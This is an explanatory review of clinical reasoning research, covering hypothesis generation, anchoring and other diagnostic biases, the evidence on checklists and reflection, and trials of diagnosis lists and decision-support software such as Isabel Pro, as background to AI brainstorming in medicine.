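# Does AI brainstorming help experts reason better, or does it anchor their judgment?

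## How clinicians form hypotheses and where their reasoning goes wrong

In AI brainstorming, a person asks an AI model for possible explanations or options and then weighs them. Doctors, auditors, mechanics and intelligence analysts all reason from incomplete evidence to a likely cause, and any of them can now describe the evidence to a model and ask what might explain it. The explanations an expert considers for a case make up the hypothesis space. A model's suggestions can enlarge that space by adding something the expert would have missed, or shrink it if the expert settles on what the model suggested and stops looking. The best evidence on when each happens comes from medicine, because researchers can show many doctors the same patient and compare their answers with the true diagnosis.

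A case from emergency medicine shows how an AI model could either improve a doctor's reasoning or anchor it. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is painful, warm and red. These symptoms fit cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection, but they also fit deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break loose and lodge in the lungs. A doctor who learned of recent surgery, immobility and oral contraceptives would have good reason to consider a clot. Suppose the patient does have one. If the doctor has settled on cellulitis and an AI model lists thrombosis among the possibilities, the doctor could order an ultrasound scan and find the clot. But if the doctor is already leaning towards a clot and gives the model a summary that leaves out the surgery, the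 model could answer "cellulitis", which is plausible enough that a tired doctor might drop the scan.

### How a diagnosis takes shape

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University began watching experienced doctors and students examine standardised patients, who are actors playing someone with a particular illness. The Michigan group asked the doctors to think aloud, while the McMaster group played back a video afterwards and asked what they had been thinking. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) is the classic account of this kind of work. Norman recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* (2005) that both groups found clinicians had several diagnoses in mind within a few minutes of meeting the patient, and gathered the rest of their information to rule those diagnoses in or out. Researchers named this the hypothetico-deductive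 method.

Early hypotheses matter because they direct the search. Elstein and Schwarz explain in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (2002) that the doctor can work out what else should be present if a hypothesis were true, and then look for it. A doctor who suspects cellulitis asks about cuts, insect bites and fever, while one who suspects a clot asks about operations and long journeys. If none of the doctor's hypotheses calls for a question about surgery, the doctor may never ask it.

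Clinicians consider few diagnoses per case. Hausmann, Zulian and colleagues (2016), in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, followed 11 junior doctors through 55 real cases in an emergency department and counted an average of 3.2 suspected diagnoses per case. Clinicians also form these hypotheses early and with little effort. Hartigan and colleagues cite interviews in which emergency physicians said they formed most of their hypotheses before the encounter or in its first five minutes.

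Not everyone accepts that these first ideas are hypotheses. According to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, the medical educator Christine McGuire objected in 1985 that a label which pops into a doctor's head looks more like pattern-matching than deduction. Elstein and Schwarz later conceded much of this. They wrote that experienced doctors recognise easy cases and test hypotheses deliberately in hard ones, and that how hard a case is depends on what the doctor knows. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* similarly describes most diagnosis in general practice as intuitive, with some clinicians testing hypotheses deliberately in complex cases. But both approaches require the doctor to retrieve the right disease from memory.

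### A memory model of hypothesis generation

The most detailed account of that retrieval is HyGene (short for hypothesis generation), a computer model that Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*. It treats thinking of a diagnosis as cued recall, in which one thing brings another to mind. According to *Hypothesis Generation* (Lange, 2011), the patient's symptoms act as cues that activate memories of similar cases. Diagnoses linked to those memories then enter a short-term store called the Set of Leading Contenders. The doctor compares the diagnoses in this set with one another to judge how probable each one is and to decide what to test next.

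People can hold only a limited number of hypotheses in mind at once. The HyGene model doesn't fix that number. It depends on the person's working memory and on the task, and it falls when the person has to attend to something else, as doctors in an emergency department constantly do. A doctor might therefore know a disease well and still leave it out of the comparison, either because the symptoms didn't bring it to mind or because the doctor was already considering as many other diseases as working memory allowed.

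What happens to a doctor's confidence when a disease is left out follows from a simple formula. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, take it from an older account of probability judgment called support theory:

*p*(A, B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

Here *p*(A, B) is the judged probability that A is right rather than B, *s*(A) is the strength of evidence the person sees for hypothesis A, and *s*(B) is the strength of evidence they see for the alternatives they have in mind. In the leg example, with invented numbers, the doctor gives cellulitis a strength of 6 and a vague "something else" a strength of 1, so cellulitis looks 6/7 likely, or about 86%. Then the doctor thinks of thrombosis and gives it a strength of 3. The judged probability of cellulitis drops to 6/10, or 60%, although the doctor has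 learned nothing new about the leg. A doctor may therefore be highly confident only because they considered few alternatives. Considering a poor suggestion also lowers confidence in a correct diagnosis.

The laboratory evidence for HyGene is decent, but one result contradicts its prediction. In two experiments, Sprenger and colleagues gave people a second task while they were judging probabilities. Their judgments became more inflated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to the separate possibilities added up to more than the probability of the whole. This is what one would expect if distracted people compare fewer alternatives. A third experiment distracted people earlier, while they were still learning the material. Contrary to HyGene's prediction, they also gave higher probabilities later, and the number of hypotheses they had generated accounted for the whole effect. The exact mechanism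 is therefore uncertain, but the experiments still link considering few alternatives to inflated judgments.

Physicians seem to think of roughly the right diagnoses, but they sometimes miss the one that matters. In *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation*, Weber, Böckenholt and colleagues (1993) gave physicians case histories that fitted both a common disease and a rarer, more serious one, and varied how many symptoms pointed to each. The diagnoses the physicians thought of, and the order in which they thought of them, reflected both the symptoms and how common the diseases were.

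### The common errors of reasoning

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before checking the alternatives. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2019), in *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, give the example of a patient with chest discomfort, heavy sweating and a raised temperature. A doctor who never asks about drug use may not consider that cocaine has cut the blood supply to the heart. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* connects this error with "unpacking failure", in which the clinician collects too little information to see the full range of possibilities.

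Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one formed or was shown. Elstein and Schwarz describe it as insufficient adjustment, in which people move away from their starting point as evidence comes in, but not far enough. A medical student told Chew and colleagues about a patient whom a visiting neurologist had diagnosed with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that usually weakens or abolishes the reflexes. Every clinician on the case repeated the diagnosis. The student tested the reflexes, found them brisk and kept investigating, and the patient turned out to have mononeuritis multiplex, which is damage to several separate nerves. This is only one student's recollection, but it is useful because the anchor came from an outside authority, much as an AI suggestion does.

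People do not always stick with their first answer. Elstein and Schwarz cite evidence that clinicians give more weight to information that arrives late in a case. Lange found the same in some of his experiments, in which students learned to diagnose invented diseases. He also found that people dropped a hypothesis when a new finding contradicted it. Anchoring is therefore a tendency that good contrary evidence can overcome, if someone obtains it.

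Confirmation bias can interfere at that point. *Exploring tutor perceptions and current practices in facilitating diagnostic reasoning* defines it as looking for information only to confirm an existing belief. For example, a doctor who suspects cellulitis might ask about cuts and fever, hear "yes" to both, and never ask about surgery. Both answers are true, but they do little to distinguish an infection from a clot. A related habit is explaining away findings that do not fit. Hartigan and colleagues mention a small study in which junior emergency doctors did this more often than experienced ones.

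People are overconfident when they are right less often than they think they are. Doctors who are right about only 70% of the diagnoses they feel 95% sure of will skip tests they should order. Hartigan and colleagues write that experience makes quick judgments more accurate, but that experienced physicians also commit to a diagnosis earlier, which makes them more prone to premature closure and misplaced certainty.

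Automation bias occurs when people follow a machine's output even though their own knowledge or the evidence should have led them to reject it. For example, many electrocardiograph machines print an interpretation above the heart tracing. A doctor makes this error by reading "normal" and sending the patient home when the tracing shows signs of a heart attack that the doctor could have spotted.

In practice the labels overlap, and several could apply to a single missed clot. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) try to distinguish them in the case of AI advice. They treat automation bias as deference, anchoring as insufficient adjustment, and confirmation bias as one-sided testing. They then propose a different effect that occurs before any of these. In HyGene's terms, an AI answer is another cue, so it can change which alternatives come to mind.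 Two doctors might trust a system equally but rely on it to different degrees because only one of them had a rival diagnosis in mind. The paper is theoretical and reports no new data, but it makes the testable prediction that AI output can change how much people rely on it without changing how much they say they trust it.

### How often diagnosis fails, and at what cost

In 2015, a committee of the US National Academies defined diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. In *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, Yen, Epling and colleagues (2026) use this definition and report that about 5% of US outpatients experience a diagnostic error and that most people will experience at least one in their lives. They also report that the resulting harm may cost more than $100 billion a year.

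The 5% figure comes from medical records. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, combined three earlier studies. Two used a computer search to find suspicious patterns, such as an unexpected return visit soon after a primary care appointment, or findings suggesting bowel cancer that nobody had followed up. The third reviewed consecutive lung cancer cases. Physicians then read the charts and counted an error wherever someone had missed an opportunity to make the diagnosis earlier. The combined rate was 5.08%, or roughly 12 million American adults a year, and the researchers estimated that about half of these errors could cause harm. Reviewers can find only what somebody wrote down, however, and Yen and colleagues point out that communication failures are especially hard to trace this way.

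*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2023) provides the best estimate of serious harm. It estimates that about 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis, with a plausible range from 598,000 to 1,023,000. The researchers multiplied the number of new cases of major vascular diseases, infections and cancers by the share that doctors miss and the share of missed cases that end in serious harm, then scaled the result up to cover other diseases. An error in any of those rates would therefore make the total wrong too.

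It is much less certain how many of these failures begin in a doctor's reasoning. Hartigan and colleagues cite a review of malpractice claims over missed or delayed diagnoses in emergency departments, which found cognitive factors such as mistakes of judgment in 96% of cases. But claims are a poor sample of ordinary practice, because people sue when something has gone badly wrong and they think someone is to blame. Not every cognitive error is a failure to think of the disease, either. Elstein and Schwarz also list misreading the evidence, especially visual evidence. They added in 2002 that nobody had established how common the various reasoning errors were, and that expert clinicians are probably right most of the time.

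### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors miss diagnoses. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry and the internist Mark Graber emphasize cognitive bias. They think doctors usually know the disease they missed, but a mental shortcut kept them from considering it. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, analysed 100 cases of error and found cognitive factors in 74% of them. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Croskerry's remedy is debiasing, in which doctors learn the common biases, learn to notice when one is affecting their judgment, and override their first intuition.

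Norman and his colleagues argue that knowledge explains more. Their case starts from studies in the 1970s, which found that experts and novices went about diagnosis in much the same way. Experts generated no more hypotheses than novices and were no faster, but their hypotheses were better, and the accuracy of the early ones strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Success on one case also said little about success on the next. The correlations were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, so performance on one case explained only 1% to 9% of the variation in performance on another. If diagnostic skill were a general way of thinking, people who did well on one case should tend to do well on others. Elstein came to accept this view, and by 2002 he and Schwarz were writing that accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of content. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education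 research* draws the same conclusion from the later literature.

However, the low correlations do not rule out bias. A shortcut could mislead a doctor on one case and work well on another, which would also produce low correlations.

Norman's side has a more damaging argument about how biases are identified after the event. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, including Norman, asked 37 physicians to read eight case histories and tick the biases they saw in each. The outcome implied that the doctor had been right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case in the first group and 3.45 in the second. They also failed to agree on which biases were present. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the highest score for any bias was 0.044. Hindsight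 influenced the physicians' judgments, which undermines every study in which reviewers who know the outcome look for flaws in the reasoning, including Graber's 100 cases and the malpractice review.

Still, the finding concerns whether biases can be detected and leaves open whether they exist. Experimenters can induce some of them, and Hartigan and colleagues cite work in which junior doctors made errors through availability bias (the pull of a recently seen case) and corrected them by reflecting on the evidence. The explanation that errors come from gaps in knowledge also has a hindsight problem. As Norman concedes, people who solve a problem probably have more knowledge of every kind about it than people who fail, so finding a gap in the knowledge of someone who failed does not show that the gap caused the failure.

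The choice between the two explanations has practical consequences. A prompt to think again may be enough for a doctor who knows about thrombosis but didn't think of it, while a doctor who has never heard of mononeuritis multiplex needs new information. The trials of simply slowing down support Norman's explanation. Hartigan and colleagues report that residents (doctors in specialist training) who were told to take their time took longer but were no more accurate. Structured reflection did better in one experiment, where it helped residents with complex cases but made medical students worse. One natural interpretation is that reflection helps only when people already have the relevant knowledge. The same question applies to checklists.

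An AI model's list of diagnoses combines both remedies, because it prompts the doctor to reconsider and names diseases the doctor may not know. Evidence that such lists help would therefore not settle which explanation is right. HyGene also suggests that many misses fall between the two explanations, in that the doctor knows the disease but no cue is strong enough to bring it to mind. Listing the correct diagnosis could be close to an ideal remedy for those misses. But a doctor who doesn't know enough to think of a disease may also not know enough to recognize a wrong suggestion.

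### Ways of measuring whether advice helped

Most experiments on AI advice use vignettes, which are written patient cases with a known answer. The doctor reads the case and writes a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, usually in order of likelihood. The most lenient scoring method counts a list as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on it. An AI model's coverage is the share of cases in which its list is correct by this standard. A stricter method counts a list as correct only if the right diagnosis comes first.

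The lenient and strict scores can differ sharply. Suppose the patient with the red leg has a clot and the doctor writes "cellulitis, deep vein thrombosis, ruptured cyst behind the knee". The list succeeds on the lenient score because it includes the clot, but fails on the strict one because the clot isn't first. The lenient score rewards long lists, so anyone can raise it by naming twenty diseases. The strict score gives no credit for second place, even though that may be enough to get the patient a scan. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* instead counted the important diagnoses that a doctor had left off the list. Its participants made such omissions even in easy cases, perhaps because doctors are less on guard when a case seems ordinary.

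Some trials grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Graders use a rubric that awards points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. A rubric score can reflect improvements that a right-or-wrong score would miss, but it can also rise because the doctor wrote a fuller answer, even if the final diagnosis is unchanged.

Researchers often also ask doctors how confident they are, as a percentage or on a scale from 0 to 10. Considering alternatives lowers confidence even when the alternatives are poor, so a change in confidence is hard to interpret without the matching change in accuracy. It is more useful to compare how confident doctors are with how often they are right. Pham and colleagues suggest also recording how many hypotheses people generate, how varied these are, and whether the information people then seek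 could distinguish between them. Few studies collect all of this, but without it researchers can't distinguish a doctor who considered four diseases and chose well from one who copied the model's first suggestion.

Average accuracy also hides how many doctors the AI's advice corrected and how many it misled. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors have the right diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. Fifteen then switch from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's right one (helpful adoption), and ten switch from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one (harmful adoption). The study would report a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, although 25 doctors had changed their diagnosis.

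## Checklists and prompts to consider alternatives

Before AI models could suggest diagnoses, doctors had two simpler ways to consider more possibilities: asking themselves standard questions such as "what else could it be?", or reading a printed list of diseases that cause a symptom. Researchers have tested both, mostly on medical students and junior doctors. The experiments with printed lists are especially relevant to AI because a model's differential diagnosis is also a list the doctor didn't write, and experimenters can decide in advance whether a printed list contains the right answer.

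### What the two kinds of checklist try to repair

In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (2011), Ely, Graber and Croskerry pointed out that pilots and nuclear plant operators had cut their errors by using checklists, and proposed that doctors do the same for diagnosis. With their general checklist, which applies to any patient, the doctor takes a complete history, examines the patient, tests the first hypotheses and then takes a "diagnostic time-out" to ask whether a bias has affected the judgment and what the worst-case explanation would be. A symptom-specific checklist lists the diseases that could cause a single complaint, with an asterisk beside those that doctors commonly miss.

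General checklists can be very short. Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning (2016), in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, propose one with four letters, TWED. T stands for threat (is there a danger to life or limb that I need to rule out?), W for wrong (what if I am wrong, and what else could it be?), E for evidence (do I have enough for or against this diagnosis?) and D for dispositional factors, such as tiredness, anger or a chaotic ward. The mnemonic is meant to help busy doctors who intend to check their reasoning but forget, by making a first diagnosis the cue to ask the four questions.

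TWED contains no medical facts, so it can help only with diseases the doctor already knows. A symptom-specific list gives a much stronger cue because it names the diseases, but a name alone does little to help a doctor who doesn't know what the disease looks like.

Neither kind addresses every failure. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in the care of 15% of the adult patients it studied. Failure to consider the correct diagnosis was common, but so were failures to order the right tests and to act on physical examination findings.

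Checklists have worked very well elsewhere in medicine, but their record in diagnosis is weaker. Zwaan and Staal, who reviewed the evidence in 2020 for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), point to the kind of error involved. The checklist for preventing infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) begins with washing one's hands with soap. Everyone on the team knows how to do this and agrees they should, so the checklist only has to keep them from forgetting. When a doctor diagnoses the wrong disease, it is usually because the plan itself was wrong, not because the doctor forgot a step. A doctor prompted with "what else could it be?" has to find the fault without any hint of where it lies.

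### Prompts, reflection and bias training

Trials of short prompts have mostly been disappointing. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a mnemonic called SLOW. Its users ask themselves whether they are sure and why, what the data lack, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. The tool had no effect on accuracy among participants ranging from medical students to senior physicians, even though the researchers chose vignettes that would induce bias, which should have given it a good chance to help.

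TWED has a mixed record. In one study with five cases, students who used it scored 18.5 out of 50, against 12.5 for students who didn't. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2017) then tested 88 final-year students on ten cases. Forty-eight had attended a two-hour tutorial on TWED and had two weeks to practise. The students judged how each new finding should change a decision, such as whether to order a heart tracing, and the researchers scored their answers against those of ten emergency physicians. The median scores were 18.65 out of 30 with TWED and 18.15 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

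The researchers then scored the two halves of the test separately. The TWED group did better on the first five cases (9.15 against 8.18 out of 15) but not on the last five (9.58 against 9.81), and some students said they had spent so long on the early cases that they had to rush the rest. The checklist may therefore help people who have time to use it. The evidence for this is weak, because the overall comparison had not shown a benefit and the researchers had assigned whole teaching groups, rather than individual students, to learn TWED.

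Deliberate reflection takes much more work. In the procedure described in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then thinks of alternatives, makes the same lists for each, and ranks all the diagnoses. If the patient with the red leg had no cut or fever, a doctor who had settled on cellulitis would have to write that down and then look for findings that favoured a clot. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends this kind of structured work specifically for confirmation bias, and suggests that a delay or a request for several early hypotheses may be enough to reduce anchoring.

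Reflection has the best evidence of any of these techniques. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants. It estimated that guided reflection improved diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, an average doctor who reflects would outscore about 65% of doctors who don't. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) also found reflection to be one of the more consistent strategies.

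However, the underlying studies are weak. Monash Health (2020), an Australian hospital network, notes in its summary of the Prakash review that the reviewers rated the results of only 5 of the 44 studies as clear and likely to be true. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) asked 186 students to diagnose cases from first impressions or after a short or long reflection exercise. Neither exercise made them more accurate. This fits the earlier finding that reflection helped residents but not students.

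*From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic teaching, describes a trial of reflection in which 79 residents diagnosed written cases that came with another doctor's suggested diagnosis. Reflection lowered the rate at which they accepted misleading suggestions from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the suggestion was correct, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%. The residents still accepted more than one in six misleading suggestions, but reflection made them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, which is more valuable than making them suspicious of all suggestions.

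Nobody knows whether teaching doctors to recognise biases makes their diagnoses more accurate. Outside medicine, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials of such training in educational settings, with 10,941 participants. In the health professions, *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* found only 13 papers, of which five concerned cognitive bias and only one was a randomised trial. Prakash and colleagues judged the studies of bias workshops too flawed to yield an effect size.

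### Lists of possible diagnoses

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of checklist is a Japanese study, *Effects of the use of differential diagnosis checklist and general de-biasing checklist* (Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda, 2013). In it, 188 medical students read five cases and wrote down their three most likely diagnoses right after reading each one, then again with one checklist and again with the other. Half of them used the checklists in the opposite order. In difficult cases, the list of diagnoses improved accuracy and the general checklist did not. In easy cases, the checklists made the students less accurate, presumably because some of them abandoned a correct first answer.

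Evidence from other studies is less clear. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, found 14 studies that measured whether a checklist improved diagnosis, and in seven of them it did. Four of the five studies that compared the same people before and after they received a checklist found an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials, which have a stronger design, did. People in before-and-after studies usually get a second attempt at the case, which may fix some mistakes whatever is on the checklist.

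Checklists of specific steps did somewhat better than checklists about thinking. Al-Khafaji and colleagues found that errors fell in five of the seven studies whose checklists set concrete tasks, such as measuring particular intervals on a heart tracing, and in four of the ten whose checklists targeted thought processes. But results for checklists of specific steps conflict. In one early study, a checklist for reading heart tracings cut errors from 279 to 70. AHRQ's reviewers report that when the same research group later compared it with a debiasing checklist and with no checklist, neither checklist improved performance overall.

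*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting (2022)* gives the best overall estimate. It pools 29 studies of checklists and reflection, with 2,732 participants. After excluding three studies that trained people with the tool beforehand, it found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (interval 0.10 to 0.29). This effect is small, about half the size that Prakash and colleagues found for guided reflection. The meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, so the advantage of lists over general prompts is plausible but not established. The average also doesn't show how much the benefit depends on whether the right diagnosis is on the list.

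### An experiment that varied the list

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested checklists with 90 fourth-year medical students at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Each case opened with a 30-second video of an actor. The student then chose from 30 tests, in any order, and had to interpret the results, which included X-rays, heart tracings and recordings of heart sounds. Three specialists who didn't know which help the student had received marked the final diagnosis right or wrong.

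The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Thirty received no help and just gave a diagnosis. Thirty-one were prompted to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The other 29 received the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses. For each of these 29 students, the list included the right diagnosis in three cases but not in the other three. A second version of the list swapped the two sets of cases, so the cases with an incomplete list were no harder on average than those with a complete one. The researchers also warned the students that the right diagnosis might be missing from the list.

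| Help given | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis on student's own list | Confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | no list written | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Prompt and list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Prompt and list without it | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4:20 |

When the list contained the right diagnosis, it raised accuracy from 49% with no help to 75%. Unlike in the Japanese study, the benefit was not limited to difficult cases. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, accuracy fell to 43%, but the drop was not statistically significant. With the bare prompt, accuracy was 53%, too close to 49% to count as an improvement.

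The printed list of 17 suggestions seems to have worked mainly by getting the right disease onto the students' own lists, which stayed about the same length. Students wrote down between three and four diagnoses per case on average, whichever kind of help they had. The right diagnosis was among them 89% of the time with a complete printed list, compared with 69% with the prompt alone.

Students who used the incomplete list thought of the right diagnosis almost as often as students who had only the prompt (66% against 69%), but they chose it as their final answer less often (43% against 53%). If the second gap is real, leaving the right diagnosis off the list made students less accurate when they chose among the diagnoses they had thought of, perhaps because a disease missing from a printed list looks less likely. The figure rests on only 87 diagnoses, so the gap could be due to chance.

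Confidence rose by about 10 points with either list, after adjusting for case difficulty and whether the answer was right. This fits poorly with the simple formula from support theory, in which thinking of more alternatives lowers confidence in the favourite. Kämmer and colleagues connect the result with many studies in which receiving advice makes people more confident. Consulting a list may have reassured students that they had been thorough.

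When the list was complete, that reassurance was roughly justified, since confidence averaged 73 and accuracy 75%. When the list was incomplete, confidence averaged 68 but accuracy only 43%. That gap was 25 points, compared with 10 points for students who had no help. The gaps are approximate because students did not report their confidence as a probability, but those with an incomplete list clearly did not realize that anything was missing.

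### How complete a list has to be

These results make it possible to estimate how good a list's coverage must be before using it is better than having no help. Let *c* be the coverage, the share of cases in which the list contains the right diagnosis. A student is then right 75% of the time in a share *c* of cases and 43% of the time in the rest. The list helps on average if

0.75*c* + 0.43(1 − *c*) > 0.49

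which simplifies to 0.32*c* > 0.06. Coverage must therefore exceed about 19%. More generally, if a list that contains the answer raises accuracy by *G* and a list that omits it lowers accuracy by *L*, the list breaks even when *c* = *L*/(*G* + *L*).

A threshold of 19% is low, and it falls to about 12% after adjusting for the difficulty of the cases. Kämmer and colleagues' adjusted estimates were a gain of 0.23 and a loss of 0.03, which gives 0.03/0.26. But the study was small and the loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.09. If the loss were 0.15, the threshold would be 0.15/0.38, or about 39%. If there were instead a gain of 0.09, even a list that never contained the answer would do no harm. Combining the largest plausible loss with the smallest plausible gain, 0.11, raises the threshold to about 58%, although it is unlikely that both are true.

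A list should also do better than asking people to write down their own alternatives, since asking takes almost no effort. When the comparison is the 53% achieved with that prompt, the list needs coverage of about 31%.

A good list would pass all of these tests if its omissions were random, as they were in Berlin, but in practice lists mostly omit rare diseases. Nobody can list every cause of breathlessness, so the writer of a list will include pneumonia and heart failure and leave off diseases that a doctor sees once in a career. Those are also the diseases a doctor is least likely to think of unaided, so the list tends to contain the answer more often when the doctor already has it than when the doctor needs help.

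Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 patients have common diseases that are on the list, and 20 have unusual diseases that are not. Without the list, doctors correctly diagnose 72 of the 80 common cases, which leaves little room to improve, and the list raises this to 74. They correctly diagnose 6 of the 20 unusual cases without the list, and the incomplete list lowers this to 4. The total is 78 with or without the list, even though the list covers 80% of cases, twice the pessimistic threshold. If missing an unusual disease is more dangerous than missing a common one, the list does harm overall.

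Software that writes a new list for each patient should have less of this problem, because it doesn't have to fit every disease onto one sheet. Its coverage still varies greatly with the cases. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* tested two such programs on cases of varying complexity, and the programs listed the expert's diagnosis in about half of the cases. Earlier studies had reported 79.5% for rare diseases and 95% for diagnoses at hospital discharge. Anyone applying the break-even calculation would therefore need to know the coverage for the kind of patient in question.

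A program with low coverage in hard cases can still be useful there. Two of the study's authors, doctors who were not specialists in the relevant fields, identified only 28% of the diagnoses in a set of 50 difficult published cases, and both programs did better. A program's usefulness depends on how often it lists the right diagnosis when the doctor would have missed it. Overall coverage doesn't measure this, so two programs with the same coverage could differ greatly in how much they help.

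### Costs, low uptake and experienced doctors

The clearest drawback of checklists is the time they take. In the Berlin experiment, a complete list added 53 seconds to an average of about three minutes, and an incomplete one added 81 seconds. That is tolerable for one patient but a burden over a full shift. A longer search could also lead to unnecessary tests, and AHRQ's reviewers warn that checklists can increase the use of laboratory tests and scans. The Berlin students ordered no more tests with a list than without one, but they were already ordering 22 to 24 of the 30 available, and ordering a test had no drawback for them except the time it took.

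Doctors also tend not to use these tools when they have the choice. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) describes a British study in which junior doctors could consult a web-based diagnostic aid for children with acute illnesses. There were 595 attempts to open it for 8,995 patients, or about one for every 15. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* suggests this may be partly because older diagnostic programs were separate from the patient's electronic record, so doctors had to type in the details themselves, whereas reminders built into the record required no effort.

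When checklist use is optional, doctors may skip the list when they need it, because a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early feels no need for one. The AHRQ reviewers also note that simple cases are often hard to tell from difficult ones in practice. Experiments make everyone use the checklist on every case, so they probably overstate how much checklists would help on a ward.

Results from students may not apply to experienced doctors. Some studies have found that checklists help novices more, possibly because experts can already recall most of what is on the list. Kämmer and colleagues add that their cases were typical presentations, and that the students may have found some difficult only because they had not yet learned enough. If the benefit is smaller for experts, a list needs higher coverage. For example, if a complete list improved an experienced doctor's accuracy by only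 0.05 and an incomplete one still reduced it by 0.03, the threshold would rise from 12% to about 38%. The loss might also be smaller, since experts have more reason to trust their own diagnosis when the list omits it, but the Berlin experiment did not include experts.

The largest test with real patients found no benefit. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, studied 1,204 adults in four Swiss emergency departments. The patients had abdominal pain, fainting, unexplained fever or vague symptoms such as weakness, all of which can have many causes. The departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel Pro, a program that suggests diagnoses from the symptoms a doctor enters. An earlier review had put its coverage at 89%, the highest of any such program. Study nurses urged the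 resident doctors to consult the program right after taking the history and examining the patient, and reminded them at least twice if necessary.

Over the next two weeks, the researchers looked for signs that a diagnosis might have gone wrong: a changed diagnosis, unplanned medical care, an unexpected transfer to intensive care, or death. At least one of these occurred in 18% of patients in each group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96, where 1 means no difference, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.30, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. Doctors ordered about the same number of tests with the program as without it, and costs did not change, which is evidence against the worry about needless testing.

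The result is surprising because coverage of 89% is far above any of the break-even thresholds. Hautz and colleagues offer several explanations. A vignette supplies all the relevant facts, so the only possible mistakes are in reasoning. In an emergency department, the doctor has to collect the facts, often while looking after several patients, and a program cannot suggest a disease based on a symptom that nobody noticed. A senior doctor also discussed every patient with the resident before discharge, and may have caught many of the errors that the program would otherwise have prevented. The outcome measure was also crude, because patients return to hospital for many reasons unrelated to a missed diagnosis.

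The program may also have failed to get doctors to consider more diagnoses. At discharge, doctors recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients in periods with the program and 78% in periods without it. They may have considered its suggestions and ruled them out before discharge, or they may have only glanced at the list. Isabel Pro listed possible diagnoses, and Hautz and colleagues suggest that a system that explained its suggestions, or engaged the doctor in a structured conversation about them, might have a different effect.

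## What doctors gain from access to a language model

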